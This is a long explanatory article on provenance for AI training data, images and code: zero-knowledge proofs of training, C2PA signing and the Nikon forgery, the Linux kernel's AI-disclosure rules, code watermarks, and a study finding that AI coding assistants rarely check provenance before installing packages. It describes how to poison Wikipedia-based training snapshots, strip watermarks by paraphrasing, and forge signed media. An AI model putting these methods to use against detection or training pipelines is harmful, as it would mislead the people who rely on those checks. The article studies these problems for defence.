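Under this scheme, the developer has to show the auditor its data and model, which many companies would refuse to do. A zero-knowledge proof of training removes that requirement. The developer publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the data and the weights without revealing them, then proves that the stated training procedure produces those weights from that data. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines these proofs so that an honest developer can always produce one, a dishonest developer can't, and the proof reveals nothing beyond the commitments.

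Proving time is the main obstacle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that VeriLoRA, a system that proves LoRA fine-tuning, takes 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning run would take 34 to 69 hours, while the training itself takes two to four minutes. Proving the full training of a large model this way is currently infeasible.

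*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is much faster because it covers a single evaluation of the finished model and none of the training steps. It takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof, however long the training took, and an auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The proof certifies an outcome of training, so on its own it can't rule out that the developer also used other data.

Proving that a model was *not* trained on something, such as a copyrighted book, is harder still. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed it as unsolved. ZkAudit, a system that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, is a partial solution. The developer commits to its dataset and proves that the model came from it. An auditor can later ask questions about the committed data, such as whether it includes the book, without seeing it. The auditor would have to define what counts as a copy, though,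 and a paraphrase might not match that definition.

### Correctly signed and still wrong

None of these tools would have detected the 58 mislabelled parcel notices, just as a signature didn't detect the flipped label in row 417. The company could have used the firm's signature to identify whom to contact, and a zero-knowledge proof to confirm that the filter was trained on those labels.

Wikipedia shows how correctly signed data could be wrong on a large scale. Many language models train on snapshots of it. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English version, Wikipedia made these snapshots twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker could therefore predict when an article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise it just before. Moderators would soon repair the live page, but the snapshot would keep the false text. Carlini and colleagues,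 who made no such edits themselves, estimated that attackers could get false text into 6.5% of the articles this way if nobody blocked their accounts.

If a Wikipedia snapshot contained vandalism, its digest would still match for every downloader, and Wikipedia's signature on it would be genuine. One suggested remedy is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the repairs that trusted moderators make in that time. Moderators undo about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so most of it would be gone before anybody computes a digest.

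## How are images, audio and video signed, and where does that fail?

Exact digests are a problem for news photographs, as they were for the pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M. Picture editors routinely crop photographs, adjust the brightness and add captions, and Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that these edits change a file's digest without changing the facts of the scene. A camera signature that covered only the original file would fail on almost every photograph a newspaper publishes.

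The industry's main format for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group formed in 2021 whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Programs can change a signed file as long as each one adds a signed record of what it did, called a manifest. The scheme's public name is Content Credentials.

### From the camera to the news site

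A photographer, Lena, takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera then does four things:

1. It writes assertions, which are short statements about the picture, such as the camera model and the fact that a camera captured it.
2. It computes a digest of the image file, leaving out the space where the manifest will go, and stores this digest as another assertion. This is the binding between the manifest and the pixels.
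3. It writes a claim, which lists the digests of all the assertions.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches its certificate.

If somebody changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the binding. If they change an assertion, it no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature fails verification.

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture in a program that also supports C2PA. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, programs add each change to the existing provenance, so this one keeps the camera's manifest and adds its own.

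| Part | Camera's manifest | Editing program's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Captured by a camera | Cropped, brightened |
| Earlier version, called an ingredient | None | Lena's original, with a link to its manifest and often a small preview |
| Binding | Digest of the original file | Digest of the cropped file |
| Signature | Made with the camera's key | Made with the editing program's key |

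Audio files work the same way. For video, the specification has a binding that can arrange digests in a Merkle tree (also used in transparency logs), so a player can check a stream piece by piece.

A reader can use a checking program to confirm that the published, cropped picture matches the newest manifest. The older manifest is harder to check because its digest covers the uncropped file, which the reader doesn't have. The reader can see that a camera signed a file, but has to rely on the editing program's record that the published picture came from that file.

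TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* lists other limits. A valid manifest can contain false assertions, and it can't show what happened to the picture before anyone signed it. Lena, for example, could have staged the flood and still got a valid manifest. Readers must also decide whether to trust the signer.

The chain also breaks if one program along the way doesn't support the format. Many press photographers sort and caption their pictures in Photo Mechanic. In February 2026, Photo Mechanic's maker was still developing C2PA support and had no release date, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026).

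### Who may sign, and how securely

As with other signatures, a checking program needs a list of certification authorities it trusts. According to C2PA (2025), its official trust list dates from version 2.0 of the specification, in January 2024. C2PA at first kept the list informally and internally. The list is now part of a conformance programme open to any authority that meets the published rules.

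The programme also assesses the cameras and programs that sign. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes two assurance levels, based on how well a product protects its keys and resists misuse. The signing certificate includes the level, so a checking program can read it. An individual device's certificate may show a lower level than the highest its model can reach.

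Version 2.3 of the specification lets a maker obtain certificates that reflect how secure a device is when it signs offline. How websites should show this security level to readers is still undecided. One platform might display it, another might hide pictures with a low level, and a third might ignore it.

A high assurance level doesn't guarantee that an image is authentic either. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, claims to have made an AI-generated picture pass as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has Level 2.

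Dates are another weak point, because most cameras that sign pictures with C2PA don't add an independent timestamp, and the owner can usually set the camera's clock to any date. If thieves steal a camera's key in June, nobody can tell from the camera's clock alone whether a picture dated May is genuine. Photo Mechanic's maker told PetaPixel that it considers timestamps crucial.

### Finding a manifest that a platform removed

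The manifest is part of the file, so a platform can easily lose it when re-saving an uploaded picture, and a screenshot of the picture never contains it.

A watermark can help recover a lost manifest. Before publication, the newspaper's software hides a short identification number in the pixels and stores the manifest in an online database under that number. If the manifest is missing, a checking program reads the number from the picture and fetches the manifest from the database. A determined attacker can remove the watermark, but platforms mostly lose manifests through ordinary processing, which a good watermark should survive.

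A program can compute a fingerprint, such as a perceptual hash, from a picture's broad features without changing the picture, then search a database for a close match. This works even without a watermark, provided someone has put the picture's fingerprint in the database. But two different pictures can have matching fingerprints, by accident or because an attacker arranged it. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that a person review possible matches, which gets expensive for a large collection.

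A program can verify a picture against a recovered manifest only if the rest of the file stayed the same. If the platform compressed the picture, its digest has changed, and the program can't distinguish that from tampering. The reader can still compare the picture with the preview in the manifest, but without a cryptographic guarantee.

Young and colleagues found that platforms display provenance in vastly different ways, so how much a reader sees depends on the platform. They recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, but this total combines manifests, watermarks and creators' own labels, so it doesn't show how often a manifest survived an upload.

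Watermarks don't always survive ordinary edits. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 images made by Meta's own generator. The detector recognised all the originals but only 45% after cropping. This account comes from AI or Not (2026), which sells a competing detector. Meta told Reuters that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

AI companies increasingly use both methods. OpenAI already attached C2PA manifests to its images, and Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces Free AI Image Verification Tool,Check Here* reports that on 19 May 2026 the company announced it was adding Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI also opened a public checking page, which now accepts images and audio files. OpenAI says the page checks for signals from its own tools. If it finds none, the file may still have come from another company's generator, or from OpenAI's if the signals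 were lost.

### The camera that signed somebody else's picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released a firmware update that added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera. Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two Z6 IIIs, soon got one to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Horshack had set up signing on only one of the two cameras. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, he used the other to photograph a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and moved the memory card to the signing camera. That camera has a multiple-exposure mode, which combines two pictures into one and can use a picture already on the card as the first. Horshack selected his graphic, then took a black second picture with the lens cap on. The camera combined the two and signed the result, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted it.

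Horshack got the camera's software to sign pixels from elsewhere without breaking any cryptography. The key stayed in the camera and the signature was genuine. The genuine provenance records on TanStack's malicious packages had the same weakness.

In the following weeks he got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed image was an exact digital copy, so a checker looking for signs of a photographed screen would have found none.

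Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and later revoked every certificate it had issued for it, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* quotes Nikon's email telling users that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid as proof of provenance.

The suspension only stopped cameras from getting new certificates. A camera that already had one could go on signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service, which would have deleted the certificate.

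Many checking programs also continued to accept the forged pictures. Revoking a certificate doesn't change the files a camera has already signed, so their signatures still verify and their digests still match. A program must look up the certificate's current status to detect the revocation. An earlier version of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification already listed this check, and the common open-source software could perform it but didn't by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures failed. He asked the developers of `c2patool`, a widely used tool, to make the check standard.

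Nikon could switch off only its own verification service, and it did so for all its cameras. heise online's *Photo news* argues that the damage was probably small because few people used the system yet. It also argues that C2PA members should test each other's firmware before release. This would take competitors some time, but a tester who tried every shooting mode might well have found this flaw.

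### Sixty combinations of signals

In a 2025 Microsoft study, Young and colleagues examined what a checking program can conclude when a company combines manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, including when attacks or errors affect some of them.

Young and colleagues assumed good conditions, in which an AI company makes the picture, signs it in its own data centre, adds a watermark, and keeps databases that link both the watermark and the fingerprint to the manifest. The manifest check can then give three results (a match, a mismatch or no manifest), and the watermark and fingerprint checks can give five each, including a server error. They identified 60 combinations that could occur and sorted them by how much each one establishes.

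Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence that the file is the one the company signed and that nobody has changed its manifest. All 20 come down to two situations:

- The picture has its manifest, the signer is on the trust list and the digest matches.
- The manifest is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy, and the digest in that copy matches the picture.

Both depend on an exact digest. A fingerprint match never gave high confidence, though investigators can use it as a lead. The study recommends that public checking sites show only high-confidence results, or at least clearly distinguish them from weaker ones, because people may read too much into a weak signal.

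These figures count types of outcome rather than files, so they don't show that a third of pictures online could be verified. According to the study, most files will have no usable signal until C2PA is more common. Young and colleagues also expect states and other advanced attackers to be able to defeat all three methods.

They are more pessimistic about devices that sign without a connection to a secure service. Data centre administrators want the signing to work properly, but a laptop's owner may want to cheat, and most operating systems let the owner change any program on the machine. A security chip can stop the owner from copying the key, but is much less able to stop a different program from using it. They conclude that a conventional offline device can't give high-confidence results. They recommend building secure enclaves into cameras and recorders, and consider phones easier to protect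 than PCs because phones already isolate apps from each other and from the owner.

The people who most need proof, such as those filming an attack on civilians, may have no internet connection. The study acknowledges that such cases need secure signing on the device.

Microsoft has an interest in these conclusions. It co-founded C2PA in 2021, according to its study *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, which recommends C2PA manifests as the default on platforms. But the finding on offline devices is unwelcome for a coalition that promotes cameras that sign images, and Buchanan's attack on a phone app supports that finding.

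### Making real pictures look fake

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real, sometimes without forgery.

Suppose an official wants people to doubt Lena's flood picture. He opens it in an AI image editor, removes a cigarette end from the pavement and posts the result. The editor adds a manifest that truthfully records the use of AI. If a platform reduces this manifest to the label "AI-generated", readers may dismiss the flood as fake. Checking the signatures would not prevent this, because they are all valid.

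The study proposes showing more of the manifest, especially the area the AI changed and a preview of the earlier version. A reader who sees a small box around a patch of pavement can judge whether the edit matters. But the preview takes up space and attention, and most people scrolling through a feed won't open it.

In the opposite attack, someone generates a picture of a flood that never happened, removes the manifest and watermark, adds an assertion that a camera captured it, and signs it with a certificate stolen from a camera. A checking program catches this only if someone has reported the theft and the program looks up revoked certificates. In the Nikon case, many programs didn't look them up.

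A third attack needs only a genuine picture with unsigned metadata, such as the date that nearly every camera stores. The attacker changes the date so that an old flood seems current or a current one seems old. A program that displays unsigned dates next to signed ones helps the attacker.

These are worked scenarios, and the study didn't test how readers respond to them. It leaves the design of labels to later research.

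Detecting AI-generated pictures from their pixels alone doesn't solve the problem. Young and colleagues speculate that good detectors could be about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators if nobody is trying to fool them. But they cite research in which the precision of off-the-shelf detectors was below 70% on difficult pictures. They also point out that people will believe a detector's mistakes more readily as it improves.

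### Proof without a name

A record of who made a picture can put that person in danger. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with people who film abuses, gives the example of an imaginary documentary filmmaker, which Masnick (2026) retells. She uses editing software that supports C2PA because her distributors require it, and the installer prompted her for her name, email address and country. She later films evidence of a company's wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The footage may be traceable to her, even though she never used AI.

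C2PA doesn't require a signer to publish a person's name. But if a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone can tell that the pictures came from the same camera, and a single picture posted under the owner's name links the owner to all the others. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI and doesn't oppose provenance as such, and its staff worked on C2PA's analysis of possible harms.

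Apple says it built a separate system, Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro partly to protect privacy. Apple (2026) also objects that an attacker can compromise a C2PA record at any point in the editing chain without viewers noticing. It adds that earlier systems sign a picture only after the phone's software has processed it, so malware could alter the picture before it is signed.

In Apple's system, the user selects a special mode, and the camera sensor signs the raw pixel values before the phone's operating system receives them. The phone's security chip signs the few details that come from elsewhere, such as the zoom. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative. If the user wants to share proof, the phone uploads the negative to Apple's servers, which check it, turn it into a viewable picture and sign that picture. The signature is the same for every user, so outsiders can't use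 it to link two pictures to one phone.

The phone also fetches a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and another after the user takes the picture. If Lena's phone fetched timestamps at 14:02 and 14:11 and she took the picture at 14:10, Apple guarantees only that she took it between the two timestamps. Gregory (2026) notes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the mode also works offline. After two days without a connection, however, the interval would be two days long.

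This design should stop Horshack's trick, because a picture on a memory card never passes through the sensor. It doesn't stop somebody from photographing a screen, such as one showing an AI-generated flood. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection. Gregory, who works at WITNESS and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, reports that Apple scores the raw data for signs of fraud but doesn't specify whether it looks for photographed screens.

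heise online considers the screen problem overrated, because a picture is convincing only if the record also shows that a credible photographer took it at a plausible place. That argument doesn't help Apple, whose system deliberately hides who the photographer is. Sony has a technical answer. Its cameras can record how far away the parts of a scene are, and its Camera Verify service for news organisations uses this depth information to distinguish a real scene from a flat screen. A forger would then need more than a good monitor, though depth data can't show whether Lena staged the flood.

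Apple's system requires a lot of trust in Apple. Its servers develop the pictures, its key signs them, and the promised anonymity depends on its cloud working as described. Apple says outside experts can examine the software that develops the pictures. It also says it can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*). That is more precise than Nikon's recall, but it also works only if the viewing program checks for revocations.

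For now, the feature works only on the main camera of the two Pro models, and according to The Indian Express' *What is Reference Image*, it was not available in the EU or China at launch because of regulatory requirements. Apple has also announced support for SynthID, so it hasn't rejected shared standards altogether.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly focused on AI-generated media. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic pictures, sound, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that AI made or altered them. Companies must do this as far as is technically feasible, but systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this. Neither Lena nor her newspaper has to sign her photograph.

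The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. A voluntary code of practice is meant to show providers how they can comply, and its drafts called for combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the marking duty would start in August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act, so a provider whose system was already on the market should check the amended text for its deadline. The duty has proved especially difficult for text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes a phased approach and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

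China's regulation on "deep synthesis" requires providers to mark AI-generated content, keep logs and add a visible label if the content could mislead the public. It also forbids anyone to delete or hide the labels. Since September 2025, further rules have required a hidden label in the file's metadata.

California's AI Transparency Act has three stages, according to Young and colleagues:

| From | Who | What they have to do |
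|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI systems | Add a hidden disclosure to pictures, sound and video, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders sold in California | Offer users the option of adding provenance data to what they capture |

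The 2027 rule is directly relevant to manifests that platforms lose. Young and colleagues warn that this rule and the one for cameras and other recording devices may spread unreliable provenance data, because "widely adopted" standards include ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. If an attacker added a false date to an old flood picture, a platform that displays all such data as provenance would show that date too.

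The study also criticises the requirement that, where technically feasible, disclosures be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Novices can already erase visible marks with free tools, and skilled attackers can remove the best invisible ones.

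## Can one record or detect which code an AI wrote?

OpenAI and other companies find text hard to mark, and source code is especially hard. A team that wants to know which parts of a program came from a model can have developers and their tools declare it when they write the code. If nobody declared it, the team can only try to infer it from the code itself.

### One commit, three participants

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to fix a crash in `mailtidy` that happens on emails with no body. She changes two lines of its answer, and her colleague Ben reviews the result. Her commit message reads:

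```
Fix crash on emails with no body

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-4.2
Reviewed-by: Ben <ben@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Ana <ana@example.org>
```

The last three lines are trailers, ordinary text in a fixed format that programs can search for. Ana uses `Signed-off-by` to certify that she has the right to submit the code. Despite its name, this trailer involves no cryptography, but she can also sign the whole commit with a private key.

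| Part of the commit | Who stands behind it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic signature | The holder of Ana's key | The files, the link to the previous commit and the whole message | Whether the message is true |
| `Signed-off-by` | Ana, in plain text | Her right to submit the code | Whether she understands it |
| `Reviewed-by` | Whoever typed it | A claim that Ben reviewed the change | Whether he did |
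| `Assisted-by` | Whoever typed it, often the assistant | A claim that this model helped | Which lines it wrote |

Ben hasn't signed anything here. If he added his own line to the message later, the commit's digest would change and Ana's signature would no longer match. His approval needs a separate record, such as the review history that the hosting platform keeps under SLSA's Source track.

The assistant could also have its own account and key. It would commit its draft under its own signature, and Ana would commit her two changed lines under hers, so anyone could compare the two commits. However, many projects squash a proposal into one new commit when they accept it, and the assistant's signature doesn't carry over. If the assistant runs on Ana's computer, she may also be able to sign her own code with its key.

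Session records give more detail. Agent Trace, an open format from the maker of the code editor Cursor, links ranges of lines in a file to the conversation and model that produced them. It can also mark lines as human or mixed. Such a record could show that the assistant wrote lines 40 to 58 and Ana rewrote lines 44 and 45, if the editing tool keeps the ranges up to date as the file changes.

### The Linux kernel's short experiment

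The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, required an AI trailer for most of 2026. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* originally asked for the tool's name and the model's version, as in Ana's commit. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened this to `Assisted-by: LLM`. He argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little or no useful information. In an earlier draft, he wrote that reviewers would still know from the short form to look carefully.

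Other developers wanted to know what the model had done. Chehab (2026) quotes Konstantin Ryabitsev, who had easily taught an agent to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Another message in the July discussion lists possible degrees of use, ending with "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

Jeff Layton of Red Hat proposed dropping the tag requirement altogether, arguing that not everybody followed it and that its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that maintainers wanted to know whether a contributor had used a language model, and that the tag already helped with many patches in his areas.

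Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that he had changed his mind by October. The maintainers discussed the tag at their summit on 8 October, and a patch to remove the rule followed the next day. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found the tag on 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%. The true share of AI-assisted changes was probably higher, because some contributors ignored the rule and at least one maintainer removed the tags before accepting patches.

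By early November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer called for the tag. It still forbids AI agents to add `Signed-off-by`. Whoever submits the code must review all of it, check the licences and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds a bug must never send the report itself and must state which fixes it couldn't test.

Other projects have different rules. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add an `Assisted-by` trailer, according to a message on the kernel mailing list that quotes LWN. Someone who later reads only the commit history therefore can't see the AI help that contributors disclosed to reviewers. NetBSD, another operating system, has banned AI-written code since 2024, and System76 bans AI content from its COSMIC desktop, according to the Russian news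 report *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026).

None of these rules is easy to enforce. In the July exchange that included Stoakes (2026), kernel developers pointed out that a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise.

### A false statement in a permanent log

Suppose Ana asks a chatbot in her browser instead, pastes its answer into the file and leaves out the `Assisted-by` line. The agent's key is never used, and a session recorder in her editor captures at most that she pasted something. Her own signature still verifies, and if she registers the commit in a transparency log, the log preserves a misleading account of who wrote the code.

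Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, calls this gap "fabrication before commit". His system gives AI assistants a tool to record the prompt, the resulting change, a digest and the time for each step of their work. It stores the full record on a public file network and the record's digest on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite unnoticed.

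An outsider can then check that a record existed by a certain time, which key submitted it, and that nobody has since reordered or deleted the history. Santos says the outsider can't learn whether the prompt was genuine or the build succeeded. He also says the guarantee turns undetectable tampering into "detectable fabrication", which is too generous, because the ledger alone can't reveal that Ana invented a prompt before submitting it.

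Santos suggests signing the data where it originates. If the chatbot's provider signed every answer, for example, Ana could prove that a particular function came from that model. But she couldn't prove that the rest of her code didn't come from a model, because she could leave out any answers she wanted to hide.

His deployment put only 14 records on a test network, the last for a fee equivalent to about $0.30. He also ran 50 synthetic records through a simulator on one computer, where storing a record typically took 0.54 seconds. From these runs he estimates fees of $18 to $35 per 10,000 records on a real network, but the gas price for the $0.30 record was 200 times the one he assumed.

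Scripts created the ledger records, and no outside AI assistant used that part of the system. The experiment shows that the software runs, but not whether developers would record their work honestly. Santos himself recommends free services such as Sigstore's log for anyone who only needs a timestamp. He also warns that prompts can contain personal data, which nobody can reliably erase once it is on a public file network.

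### Why code has little room for a watermark

A watermark would not depend on Ana's honesty, because the model would leave the evidence in the code. A language model writes code one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, then makes the green tokens more likely to be drawn. A detector with the key counts the green tokens, which should make up about 50% of code without the watermark.

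The nudge works only where more than one next token would work. The model might name a variable `count` or `total`, but after `for i in range(10)` the next token is almost certainly a colon, and a different one would probably break the program. Text with few places where the next token could vary has low entropy.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 75% where the model has a free choice and has no effect elsewhere. If a fraction `f` of `n` tokens is free, the expected surplus of green tokens is `0.25·f·n`. Chance alone typically moves the count by about `0.5·√n`. The strength of the signal is the ratio of the two:

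`z = 0.5 · f · √n`

For 200 tokens of prose with three quarters of them free, `z` is 5.3, which would almost never happen by chance. For code of the same length with a tenth of its tokens free, `z` is 0.7, which is too low to be useful. The code would have to be about 56 times as long, or over 11,000 tokens, to reach the same `z` as the prose.

SWEET, an earlier code watermark, leaves out the predictable tokens. If the detector counts only the 20 free tokens in the example, it should find about 15 green ones instead of the 10 expected by chance. This raises `z` to 2.2, just short of the 2.3 needed for a 1% false-positive rate.

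Even this signal is easy to weaken. If Ana renames a variable, she replaces a token that may have carried the mark, and in designs that use the preceding tokens, she also disrupts the count for the next few. A formatter removes any signal in the spacing and line breaks. She can also ask another model to rewrite the function, then run her tests to check that it still works. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof requires an attacker who can judge quality, and Ana can do part of that with little effort by running her tests.

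### PromptMark

SWEET needs access to the model's probabilities, which customers of commercial models usually don't have. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) instead adds the watermark by giving the model instructions. A program uses a secret key to choose green letters from those that programmers most often use to begin names. It prompts the model to start variable names and comments with those letters. It then runs the code's tests and measures the watermark, and if either result is poor, it prompts the model to try again.

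The detector extracts the names and comments and counts how many start with a green letter. In human-written code, 52% to 62% do so by chance. At a rate of 55%, all six names in a six-name function would be green by chance in 2.8% of cases (0.55^6), which is above the 1% threshold, so a function needs at least eight names to reach it.

Fahad and colleagues tested PromptMark on the MBPP and HumanEval exercises. They also ran SWEET on a Qwen model.

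| Watermark and model | Exercises | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMark, Gemini 2.5 Flash | MBPP | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| PromptMark, Gemini 2.5 Flash | HumanEval | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| PromptMark, Claude Sonnet 4 | MBPP | 87.0% | 94.0% |
| PromptMark, Claude Sonnet 4 | HumanEval | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| SWEET, Qwen | MBPP | 44.0% | 72.0% |
| SWEET, Qwen | HumanEval | 45.0% | 54.0% |

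The SWEET results come from outside researchers, Fahad and colleagues, but they were presenting a competing method and tested the two methods on different models. Only 44% of the SWEET programs for MBPP passed their tests. The researchers attribute the low pass rate to the watermark, but they don't report Qwen's pass rate without it.

PromptMark's false-positive rate depends on who wrote the code. Suppose a human programmer habitually starts 65% of the names in their code with green letters, while the detector's baseline is 55%. In a program with 100 names, the chance of a false alarm rises from about 1% to more than a third. Fahad and colleagues recommend measuring each developer's habits first, which isn't possible for a stranger's first contribution.

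Editing code can make PromptMark's mark harder to detect. Detection was scored by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen marked program as more suspicious than an unmarked one, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing comments lowered the AUROC only from 0.98 to 0.95, but it fell to 0.71 when another AI model paraphrased the code and renamed variables. A developer who wants to hide AI use would never switch PromptMark on, so it mainly suits a company that controls its employees' tools.

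Other detectors work without a watermark by looking for habits of style, such as how a programmer chooses names, writes comments or nests loops. As with detectors for unmarked pictures, somebody has to measure their false-positive rate on examples of known origin, and that rate may not hold for a different project or a newer model.

The kernel's numbers show what even a known rate of 1% would mean. Suppose the 1,884 tagged changes were all the AI-assisted ones, every model had a watermark, and a detector did as well as SWEET did on MBPP. It would catch about 829 of them and miss 1,055. It would also flag about 166 of the other changes, so one flag in six would be on a change made without AI.

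### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text because of the EU's marking duty. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. When several words would do, the method uses a key and the few preceding words to choose between them, instead of an ordinary random number. It does not favour certain words overall.

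BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains how a detector uses the key to compute `m` values, each 0 or 1, for each of `n` tokens. These values average one half in human text, with a typical deviation of `√(1/(4mn))`, and more than one half in watermarked text. Making a text four times as long halves the deviation, so longer texts are easier to classify.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Code, the company's coding agent, among the products with the watermark. But the watermark doesn't apply where the output has to be exact, and Anthropic states that code generally carries less of it than other text. Anthropic gives comments as an example of where it can go. If most of a program's watermark is in the comments, deleting them will remove most of it. Anthropic has published no error rates for prose or code.

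A detected mark indicates that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it can't distinguish code that Claude wrote from code that Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that even proofreading, formatting or translating a person's text may trigger detection. As with pictures, a missing mark doesn't prove that AI wasn't involved, and the sample may also be too short for detection. For six older Claude models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Raschka notes that somebody can remove the mark by having a model without a watermark rephrase the text, though the text may get worse.

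Most maintainers couldn't run the check anyway, because in early December 2026 the detector was in private preview for regulators, researchers, the media, some companies and similar groups. Ben could apply for access, but an open-source maintainer with a suspicious patch doesn't obviously belong to any of those groups.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, thinks the disclosure rule was foolish. In the October dispute he argued that maintainers should expect contributors to understand their changes, whatever tools they used. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that bad-faith work would be harder to weed out without some form of disclosure. Torvalds suggested that Pinchart prove his own understanding by submitting code without using a compiler.

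The comparison with a compiler isn't quite fair, because a compiler translates the programmer's code by fixed rules, while a language model may add a flaw that nobody asked for. But Torvalds is right about the decision to accept a patch. An attacker will leave out the tag, so reviewers must check untagged patches just as carefully. An insecure download function exposes the same files whether Ana or a model wrote it, and a person has to answer for the change either way, because a model can't. Kernel developers now also use language models for review, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), so a tag for AI involvement would soon apply to almost everything.

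Recording the model's version with each commit helps if somebody later discovers that one version has a backdoor, like the one Tran and colleagues planted, or often makes a particular mistake. A company with these records can search for the code to recheck, as the labelling firm did with version 3 of its instructions. The kernel gave up this ability in July, when it replaced the model's version with "LLM". A company can record the version internally without advertising anybody's product. Incomplete records can still speed up the search, but code without an entry needs checking too.

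## Do AI coding assistants check provenance before they install software?

A provenance record for `mailtidy` protects the company only if somebody compares it with the expected source before installing the package. Developers now often leave installation to an AI coding assistant, which may not make that comparison.

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested this on six open-source research projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing, drawn at random from a screened list. Shan made nine copies of each project:

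- one unmodified copy, as a control
- four copies with one valid signal each: an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation, or a file naming the project's official channels
- two copies with a signature or attestation from an identity that the project had not named
- one copy with all four valid signals
- one copy whose own metadata was inconsistent, for example about which paper to cite

In each trial, an assistant received one copy in an isolated container and had to install it. One of Shan's two harnesses required approval before every command, which a script always gave, and the other ran commands directly. Shan ran 1,920 trials across three models. Shan deposited the plan eight days before the first trial and scored the assistants by the files they opened and the commands they ran, ignoring what they said about themselves.

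| Model | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding | Ran a verification command | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, on a local computer | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | No fee |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 | $0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 | $0.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 | 0 | $0.05 |
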